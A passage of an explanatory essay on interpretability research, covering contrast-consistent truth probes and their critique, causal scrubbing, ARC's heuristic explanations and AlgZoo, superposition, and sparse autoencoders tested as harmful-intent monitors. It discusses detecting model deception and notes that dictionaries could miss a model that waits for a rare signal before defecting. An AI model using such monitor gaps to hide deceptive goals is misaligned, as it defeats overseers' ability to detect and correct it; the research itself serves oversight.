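averaged over all the questions. The first term measures consistency, because the two probabilities should add up to one. On its own, a probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything. The second term penalises this by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. The loss doesn't determine which group of answers means "true", so in their tests Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

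They tried the method on six models and ten datasets of questions about subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias toward one answer. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%, which the researchers treated as a ceiling.

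Burns and colleagues cared less about the four-point gain than about what happened when a model's outputs were wrong. They put a series of incorrectly answered questions before each new question, hoping that the model would imitate the errors while still representing the right answer internally. For one model, UnifiedQA, output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seems to have recovered knowledge that the outputs didn't reflect, though the unusual format, rather than the falsehoods, may have caused the drop in output accuracy. A footnote in the paper reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

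Their own results also cast doubt on the role of the consistency condition. They tried two simpler methods that divide the pairs into two groups based on the difference between each pair's activations, without requiring probabilities to add up to one. These scored 70.1% and 70.2%, about a point below CCS.

### How an irrelevant word gets a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), a group based mostly at Google DeepMind, disputed the central assumption in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes/no property of a question, even one unrelated to the answer, can reach the best possible CCS loss.

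To prove this, suppose someone adds a random word, either "shed" or "banana", to the end of every question. When the word is "shed", the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text. When it is "banana", the outputs are reversed. For a "shed" question, the consistency term is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence term is [min(1, 0)]² = 0. For a "banana" question, the terms are [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and [min(0, 1)]² = 0. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the probe detects only which word was added.

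This proves that such a probe can exist, but not that training will find it, or even that a linear probe could do the same with a real model's activations. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added one of the two words at random to film reviews, which a probe should classify as positive or negative, and fed them to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Of the 50 CCS probes they trained from different random starting values, a substantial number identified the added word every time. The simpler grouping methods mostly identified the word too.

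The next experiment used a more natural distraction than ending questions with "banana". Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave an opinion of the review that the researchers had randomly assigned to her. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and the prompt didn't include her answer to the current question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on the company texts while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer this time.

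Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to have found Alice's beliefs inside the model. In the version with her stated opinion, the probes might have detected only whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched. Whether they detected her beliefs or just this match, the probes hadn't found what the model knew about the review.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding further consistency conditions would be enough. A language model predicts text by people with many different views, so it probably helps the model to represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Burns had responded to an earlier form of this worry by saying that only a few such features would exist, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be far too many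 for that.

### Two problems with one name

Burns and colleagues cite ARC's problem as similar to theirs but do not claim to have solved it. They describe ARC's problem as a worst-case theoretical one and their own as an empirical one "that we can make progress on using current models". Raising accuracy from 67% to 71% without labels is progress by their standard, but it has no bearing on whether a breaker in ARC's game can find a counterexample.

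One counterexample takes the yes/no property in the proof to be "a human who watched the footage would say yes". A probe that reads this property has zero loss, and it is ARC's human simulator. The consistency condition therefore gives no reason to prefer the direct translator, and finding such a reason was the whole difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues in effect made a breaker's argument, then tested whether the failure occurs in a real model, which ARC's theorists had not done.

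The term "eliciting latent knowledge" took on a looser meaning as it spread. Christiano and colleagues specified that their questions concern objective facts about the outside world, such as whether a camera is working, and not what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the open research group EleutherAI, describes the problem as a lack of surefire ways to understand the "beliefs" of trained models. A probe that recovers a model's opinion of a film review fits this description, even though people can judge the review without help.

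Later work on truth probes had the same practical aim and the same difficulty. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes only the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and that the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge. It proposes clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately. This helps with distractions such as the added word "banana", but it doesn't separate the model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

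Another approach is to build a model whose errors researchers already understand. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers could usually recover the correct answer in those cases, though less reliably on questions harder than the ones used to train the probes. This is closer to ARC's setup than the film reviews are, because it tests whether a reporter trained on easy questions stays accurate on hard ones. But nothing in this training rewards a model for hiding the correct answer from a probe.

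These probes avoid the banana problem by learning from labelled examples, but this brings back the older problem of finding out what the model knows. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the labels have to record that knowledge, which may differ from what people know, and nobody has a well-defined procedure for identifying it. Labelling is even harder for deception. Burns and colleagues suggested that an agent playing Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying to other players, might represent internally that it is lying, and that a probe could detect this. They didn't test the idea because they knew of no suitable setup for studying models that actively lie. Even with one, someone labelling false statements would have to separate attempts to mislead from ignorance and role-play.

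### Causal scrubbing on a small example

A probe reads one piece of information at a time. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley, developed a test for explanations of whole computations. Their paper, *Causal Scrubbing*, begins by objecting that interpretability researchers had been checking their explanations with ad hoc methods. It proposes stating an explanation precisely enough for a computer to work out which changes to the network should make no difference, then making all of those changes at once.

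Suppose a small network takes three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. One proposed explanation is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D returns "true" if either check succeeds. Under this explanation, the third number and component C don't matter.

To test this explanation on the input (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is "true", the algorithm works backward from the output:

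1. Only D's answer should matter to the output. So the algorithm picks another input at random for which D should also say "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For that input, A should find a number above 3, and B should not. The algorithm picks a new input for each component that agrees on its own check. For A it might pick (6, 1, 9), and for B (2, 3, 5).
3. A should use only the first number, so the algorithm keeps the 6 and replaces the other two with numbers from a random input. In the same way it keeps the 3 for B and replaces the rest.
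4. C shouldn't matter at all, so the algorithm takes C's activation from any random input.
5. It feeds these activations from A, B and C into D and compares the network's answer with "true", the right answer for the original input.

If the explanation is correct, the network should still answer "true", even though it is now running on a mix of unrelated inputs. If A actually used the third number, the swap in step 3 would often produce a wrong answer. The algorithm repeats the process many times and averages the results. On the usual scale, 100% means the network does as well as it did before any swaps, and 0% means it does no better than when the correct answers are shuffled at random.

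This is activation patching applied to every part of an explanation at once. Redwood Research prefers it to setting activations to zero, a value that a component may never produce on its own.

The team tested a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They proposed that two attention heads check that the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Adding a detailed account of the first two heads recovered 88% of the network's performance, and adding a detailed account of the third instead recovered 84%. Adding both recovered only 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps and has more chances to be wrong.

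The team also studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it there. In a two-layer language model, the standard explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. Including several more routes by which information reaches the heads raised this to 86%.

An explanation can score high on causal scrubbing and still be wrong. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the method can't show which one a component detects. It also tests only inputs in the dataset, so it would miss a network that misbehaves only on other inputs. Low scores are hard to interpret too. A few months after publication, one of the researchers admitted being confused about what the percentages meant. An explanation that recovers half the performance might be nearly complete for some safety purpose or useless for it.

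In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposed formal statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. The tests checked whether each circuit preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit contained any unnecessary parts.

### Proofs and heuristic arguments

Mathematics has a stricter standard for explaining why a claim is true. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to meet it by proving lower bounds on a small network's accuracy. One of them, Lawrence Chan, had also worked on causal scrubbing.

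The network picks the largest of *K* numbers. A brute-force proof of its accuracy would run it on every possible input, which explains nothing and soon becomes impractical. Four numbers with 64 possible values each give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Someone who understands the network can shorten the proof by treating many inputs together, for instance by showing that one component always favours larger numbers. But a shorter proof usually guarantees a lower minimum accuracy, because it ignores details.

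Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and checked that they carried over to networks trained from 151 random starting points and with four values of *K*. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. They also found a serious obstacle they call "compounding structureless errors". A trained network carries out its algorithm only approximately, and the small deviations follow no pattern that a proof can use.

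Suppose a network has 100 deviations, each shifting a result up or down by 0.01. A proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way, for a total of 1. If they are independent, the typical total is only about 0.1. With many layers, the gap between the worst case and the likely case can become so large that the proof guarantees nothing useful.

ARC had been working on heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs and avoid this problem. A heuristic argument may assume that the deviations are independent until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. It gives a best estimate rather than a guarantee, and a later argument can overturn that estimate. Redwood Research says that this work strongly influenced causal scrubbing, whose results can also be revised when someone points out a mechanism that an explanation left out.

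ARC needed a way to tell good heuristic arguments from bad ones. In June 2024, ARC researcher Jacob Hilton published *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which proposes one. Surprise accounting adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts are that someone must accept to follow an explanation, and how surprising the network's performance remains afterward. A fact as unlikely as a correct guess at a coin toss adds one bit. An explanation made up of many coincidences therefore scores badly even if every one of them is true.

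### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC has since applied these ideas to very small networks. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to ARC, researchers who want to understand networks fully have spent too much effort on partial accounts of enormous models and too little on complete accounts of slightly complicated ones.

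ARC defines an explanation here as a mechanistic estimate, which predicts a network's performance from its weights without testing it on examples. For practical purposes, ARC asks whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation. For a full understanding, the total surprise must be no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network.

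The smallest network in ARC's worked examples has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input, so finding the second-largest means finding the smaller one. The difference between its two outputs is a linear function of the inputs in each of six regions. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a pair of coefficients must be almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. ARC calculated from this that the network makes about one error in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

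The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the four easy regions adds 4, and the two close matches add about 22. ARC considers this a full understanding because making the coefficients match plausibly took about that much work during training.

ARC more or less understands the next network, which has 32 parameters and takes three numbers as input. The one after that has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC does not fully understand it, despite substantial effort.

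Some parts of the network are clear. The values of one pair of neurons always add up to the largest number read so far. When a new number arrives, the first neuron stores the sum of the pair's previous values, and the second stores the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. If the network reads 3, 5 and 2, the pair holds (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). Three more neurons build on this pair to compute the largest number with one position left out, which helps find the second-largest.

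But the network has 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that are hard to interpret this way. ARC's researchers used what they had learned to build a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy. Even so, they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one, or use their partial account to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. ARC would regard an estimate that matched random testing on this network as a major research breakthrough.

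Large language models have billions of parameters and can easily do these tasks, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand them fully should be able to understand AlgZoo first. Safety may not require an account of every neuron, since a partial explanation may be enough to catch a particular fault. But the standard has a practical purpose, which is to help estimate the risk of rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of including such a case. An estimate derived from the weights might reveal the risk without an example, and ARC names estimating low probabilities as one of its main applications.

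### What theorists and experimenters exchanged

ARC contributed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the habit of rejecting any method that has a plausible counterexample, while the experimenters contributed probes, datasets and ways of editing activations. The two groups had close personal ties. Burns and colleagues thank Christiano for discussions. Farquhar and colleagues, who include Vladimir Mikulik, an author of the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, thank both Christiano and Burns. The theorists also borrowed methods from the experimenters. ARC analyzed its 432-parameter network neuron by neuron, much as the Clarity team had done with curve detectors.

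Redwood and ARC still used "explanation" for different things. Redwood meant a claim about which parts of a network matter and what each one represents. ARC means whatever yields a good estimate, whether or not a person can read it. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), who include philosophers and linguists, do want explanations that people can understand. *Causal Abstraction* defines the field's goal as finding "intelligible algorithms" that simplify a network faithfully.

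Their test resembles causal scrubbing, which Redwood developed separately, but it also checks changes that should alter the output. In the example above, the network should output "false" for (2, 1, 9). If a researcher copies B's activation from an input whose second number is 6, the output should become "true". An explanation passes if it predicts such changes correctly. An account of the same network could meet ARC's standard even if no person would recognise it as an algorithm.

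Causal scrubbing also led to an unusually clear change of mind. In 2022, the Redwood team expected it to be a big part of its future interpretability work. Buck Shlegeris, a team member, later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which had led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later. He had come to believe that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and that nobody was likely to. The results had much less effect on others. Shlegeris thought few people adopted the method partly because it made their explanations look bad, though another researcher replied that it had confirmed earlier explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic. Shlegeris now advises people who work with model internals to judge their methods by their performance on practical tasks.

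## Sparse autoencoders as a shared tool, and the tests they failed

For about two years, much of mechanistic interpretability revolved around the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAEs offered a way around the problem of neurons with several unrelated meanings, which had troubled Olah's team. They also appealed to people with different aims, because a dictionary of everything a model represents would help both those who want to understand networks and those who want to know whether a model is hiding something.

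### Three features in two dimensions

Olah's team had explained such neurons by superposition, in which the directions of features overlap so that more of them fit into a layer. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the network has to keep track of three features. It can give each feature an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *w*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

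The network stores an input by adding the arrows of the features that are present. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored point by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, adding the two products, and replacing a negative total with zero. This last step is called rectification, and the curve detectors in InceptionV1 use it too.

| Features present | Stored point | Scores before rectification | Readout |
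|---|---|---|---|
| First only: (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second: (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three: (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature present, the overlap produces scores of −0.5 for the other two, but rectification removes them and the readout is perfect. With two present, both come out at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the layer stores nothing. The scheme is useful only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each feature occurs independently in one in twenty inputs, only about 5% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one.

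*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. The team, mostly at Anthropic and including Olah, trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones as perpendicular arrows and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without rectification never stored more features than they had dimensions, because every overlap added more error than storing the extra feature removed.

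The changes from one arrangement to the next were abrupt. Elhage and colleagues found that networks can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them. They trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which would take 200 neurons with the straightforward method.

They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure about the pentagons. A large layer has far more room than the triangle suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers have since studied the toy network itself. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) studies which sets of arrows can represent any sparse input well, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that pack in every feature from those that pack in some and drop the rest.

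### A list of everything a model represents

Elhage and colleagues found superposition interesting as natural science, comparing it to the many crystal structures of ice and the old problem of how electrons would spread out on a sphere. But they wrote that much of their interest came from safety, because they wanted to be confident that a model would never "deliberately deceive" anyone. The most promising route they saw was to list all of the model's features. Researchers could then make claims about every feature, including that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. In a network without superposition, the neurons would provide this list, but in a network with superposition, researchers must first recover the directions that represent features.

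This goal recasts a theory-first problem, detecting a hidden aim, in terms of the features that experimenters study. A complete dictionary of features would help if deception must involve some identifiable feature, but the toy networks provide no evidence on whether it does.

Superposition also undermines an approach that takes less work. A researcher might record a model's activations on known examples of deception, then check whether its activations on a new input point in a similar direction. When features overlap, unrelated ones can point in similar directions, so a match may not indicate deception.

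Nobody had settled what the list should contain. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, and nobody can check it on an existing model without training a much larger one. They had also considered calling any function of the input a feature, but then "cat plus car" would count. Limiting features to properties that people understand would exclude anything a protein-folding model had learned that chemists didn't know.

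### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first turns an activation **x**, which is a list of numbers, into a much longer list of strengths, one for each direction in the dictionary. The second multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

**x̂** = **c** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Here **d**ᵢ is the *i*-th direction and *f*ᵢ is its strength. The SAE learns the directions, the weights **e**ᵢ that detect them, and the offsets *b*ᵢ and **c**. Training minimises

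loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁‖**d**₁‖ + *f*₂‖**d**₂‖ + …)

averaged over a great many activations, where ‖ ‖ means length. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second charges for every direction in use, so that most strengths end up at zero, and λ sets the price. Researchers often call each learned direction a feature. Others call it a latent, which leaves open whether it corresponds to anything the model itself uses.

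Mathematicians have stronger methods than SAEs for this kind of problem. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose SAEs partly because they handle very large datasets and partly because a stronger method might recover features the model can't access. An SAE resembles a layer of the model, so it should be about as good at recovering features as the model is.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

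Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, had first tried to train networks without superposition, but found that neurons could still have several meanings. To see why, suppose that four equally likely features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron comes on only for A, the network can predict A's word with probability 1 but must otherwise split its prediction evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it comes on for A or B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training reduces the loss, it favors the neuron with two meanings.

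The team turned to dictionaries instead. It recorded 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and trained SAEs on them with 512 to 131,072 latents. The 4,096 latents it studied most closely included some for Arabic script and for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The same latents tended to appear in a second model trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This supports the universality claim in *Zoom In*, although the two models had the same design and training data.

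Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic took no position on whether models are made of features or features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working, but didn't find a satisfactory one. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues had independently developed the approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), and their manuscript was already circulating when the Anthropic paper came out.

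*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs would work on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The team trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the model's middle layer. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, though the SAE had learned only from text. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. However, about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

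Templeton and colleagues also found latents related to lying, power-seeking and "treacherous turns", Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that cooperated while it was weak turns on its makers. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to conclude much from this, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling any lies. A latent that responds to stories about treacherous machines might be active when an honest model summarises such a story.

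### Latents that split and latents that go missing

Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one latent covered base64. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third, which puzzled the team at first, responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for that distinction, so the episode shows that an SAE can find features researchers didn't anticipate. But it also raises the question of how many base64 features the model has, because the answer seems to depend on the dictionary's size.

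The loss partly explains this. In the triangle, an SAE can reconstruct the stored point (0.5, 0.87) with *w*₁ and *w*₂ at full strength, for a penalty of 2λ. If its dictionary has room for a fourth arrow pointing at (0.5, 0.87), it can use that arrow alone, for a penalty of λ. The fourth arrow stands for a combination of two input features rather than a feature of its own, but training favours it because its penalty is lower.

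Feature absorption has a similar cause. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present whenever a text mentions a dog. Using two separate latents incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single latent pointing along it incurs a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The "dog" latent therefore comes to include the animal direction, and the "animal" latent doesn't activate for dogs but still works normally for cats and horses. On inspection, it would look like a clean "animal" latent with inexplicable gaps. A "deception" latent with a gap of this kind would mislead an auditor who trusted it, because it could stay inactive when deception was present.

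### Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had said in an earlier progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported on an attempt to find out whether the work on SAEs had been worthwhile. They couldn't check an SAE against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they ought to help with some ordinary task now.

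The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's request to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on requests unlike those in the training data. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer of them.

They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply with a forbidden request. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful, for instance by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous question. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 1,014 similar ones, then on 3,850 from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks and disguises.

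Smith and colleagues scored an ordinary linear probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.0 on both the training data and the similar examples, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

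The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions to check whether the SAE had lost useful information. These probes scored only 0.0018 below the original probes on familiar test requests, but 0.048 below them on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra training on chat data.

With a baseline at 0.999, the SAE probes could at best have tied. They also contributed to the linear probe's score. An early version of the SAE probes relied on a latent for question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They then removed such giveaways before training the final probes. Unlike linear probes, SAEs also don't need labelled examples, which was a large part of their appeal to anyone worried about unknown dangers. But if an SAE has no good latent for a concept that the model demonstrably represents, researchers have less reason to trust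 it on concepts that nobody can check.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell what had gone wrong. Harmful intent may be too vague to be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have missed the right directions. They were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. The result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups were getting similar results. They cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. They also mention a contrary result from researchers at Anthropic, who found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology.

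Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and corrupted labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to simpler methods didn't reliably improve on the simpler methods alone. The simpler methods could also find accidental patterns like the question marks. Two of the researchers, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind project, so the studies are not fully independent.

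DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research lower priority, an early step towards the broader change of strategy that *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later explained. The team kept using SAEs to explore datasets and puzzling behaviour, but suspected that the field had over-invested in them.

### Repairs and replacements

Researchers have fixed some of the faults in SAEs, though the fixes sometimes introduced new ones. The original penalty, on the total strength of the active latents, makes strengths too small. If the true strength of a latent is 1 and its direction has length one, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, where *f* is the strength the SAE assigns. This is smallest at *f* = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE gives 0.9. One remedy is to penalize the number of active latents instead of their total strength. This limits how many latents are active on average but not how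 often any one of them fires, and some latents began to fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, often with no pattern that anyone could interpret. The DeepMind team largely eliminated these latents by adding a penalty for frequent firing.

Smith and colleagues were more impressed with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. These train small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself. This keeps general latents active in cases that more specific latents would otherwise cover alone, and it reduced absorption considerably. Smith and colleagues still doubted that any kind of SAE would soon transform the field.

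A more radical alternative is parameter decomposition, which splits the model's weights, or parameters, instead of its activations. Ideally, each resulting component does one job. Lee Sharkey, who worked on the SAE paper by Huben and colleagues and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the components must add up to the original weights, that as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and that each should be as simple as possible. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, a researcher should be able to delete it without affecting the model's answers about tax law.

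In the triangle example, the weights are the three arrows, so a successful decomposition has three components with one arrow each. For the input (1, 0, 0), deleting the second and third components leaves the readout at (1, 0, 0). For (1, 1, 0), deleting the third leaves the readout at (0.5, 0.5, 0), but deleting the second changes it to (1, 0, 0). So the second component affects the readout for that input and the third does not. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues as a test because the right components are known in advance.

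By 2026 the method had reached language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from Goodfire and its collaborators, looks for components that preserve a model's behaviour even when an adversary chooses which of the supposedly unnecessary ones to delete. This is closer to ARC's worst-case approach than to averaging over random deletions. However, it tests the researchers' explanation against an adversary, not against a model that conceals how it works. The paper presents its components as a basis for further analysis, with much still to be done, and does not show that the method would have passed DeepMind's test.

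### Whether the field has a paradigm

Sharkey described parameter decomposition as part of a larger argument about the state of the field in 2025. He disagrees with the many researchers who still describe interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, much as Olah and colleagues had in *Zoom In*. A paradigm is a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution, and he thinks interpretability inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of mind through artificial neural networks.

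He points out that both fields look for representations spread across many neurons. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what a neuron in the visual system does by finding what makes it fire, much as Olah's team did. Neuroscientists also ablate parts of a brain, by burning or cooling them. They have known about neurons with several meanings, which they call "mixed selectivity", since at least the late 1990s, and used sparse dictionaries even earlier. Sharkey is unhappy that interpretability inherited so much from neuroscience, because neuroscience has made slow progress.

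He sees two waves within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, showing that networks contained any interpretable structure was an achievement. That wave ended in a crisis over neurons with several meanings. The second began with *Toy Models of Superposition* and continued with dictionary learning. By 2025 it was also in crisis, over feature splitting, feature absorption, and the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. He thinks the DeepMind results were the final trigger for this second crisis.

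Parameter decomposition might start a third wave, though he stresses that it hadn't yet done so. It would define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, which makes computations more fundamental than representations. It should also limit feature splitting. An SAE can have any number of latents, but parameter components must add up to the original weights, so they can't multiply freely or leave anything out.

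Adam Shai, who trained as a neuroscientist and now works on a mathematical theory of what networks represent, agreed about neuroscience but was more pessimistic. Researchers can run almost any experiment on a language model, yet with borrowed ideas they hadn't got very far, and he took this as weak evidence that the framework is wrong. He also doubted that parameter decomposition was so different from what came before. To show this, he rewrote part of Sharkey's essay as an argument for "Activation Decomposition", and it read about as well. He suspected that people use "feature" loosely, sometimes meaning a representation and sometimes just an SAE latent. Sharkey replied that he meant the new method to resemble the old one, because he had designed it to solve the old one's problems.

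Another commenter questioned whether components that add up to the original weights leave nothing out, since a researcher might explain many small components but fail to make sense of a large one. Someone else asked what would happen if two unrelated mechanisms both needed the same weights at full strength. With enough overlap, the only valid decomposition might be the whole model.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who posts as TsviBT, objected to the vocabulary. He asked what word people should use, if "pre-paradigmatic" was wrong, for a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for "the parts of the field-to-be that really matter". Another commenter suggested saying that the field lacks good paradigms. Benson-Tilsen wanted a single word because he thought such fields have something in common that should affect how people do research in them and how they recruit.

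Sharkey and TsviBT could both be right, because they judge a paradigm by different criteria. Sharkey judges it by what researchers share, and they do share concepts and methods. TsviBT judges it by whether it can deal with the problem that makes the field important to him. Shai asked what anyone should do differently depending on whether the field has a paradigm, and Sharkey conceded that the question might make little practical difference. But it has some effect on what would count as success. Under Sharkey's description, a better decomposition that resolves the known anomalies is progress, while TsviBT would presumably want to know first whether it helps with alignment.

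### One tool and several purposes

SAEs made it easy to postpone such questions, because a partial dictionary looks like a step toward a complete one. A partial dictionary is enough for a scientific result, since finding the same thousand latents in many models would teach researchers something about networks, whatever else those models contain. But the safety argument of Elhage and colleagues requires a complete dictionary, because a missing feature could be involved in deception.

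An SAE learns only from the activations in its training data, so rare features are the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed silent throughout a sample of tokens. A latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have stayed silent in about nine out of ten samples of that size. Such a dictionary could easily miss a model that waits for a rare signal before it defects. DeepMind's team had a third purpose, reliable monitoring that takes little compute, and its test is better evidence about that purpose than about the other two.

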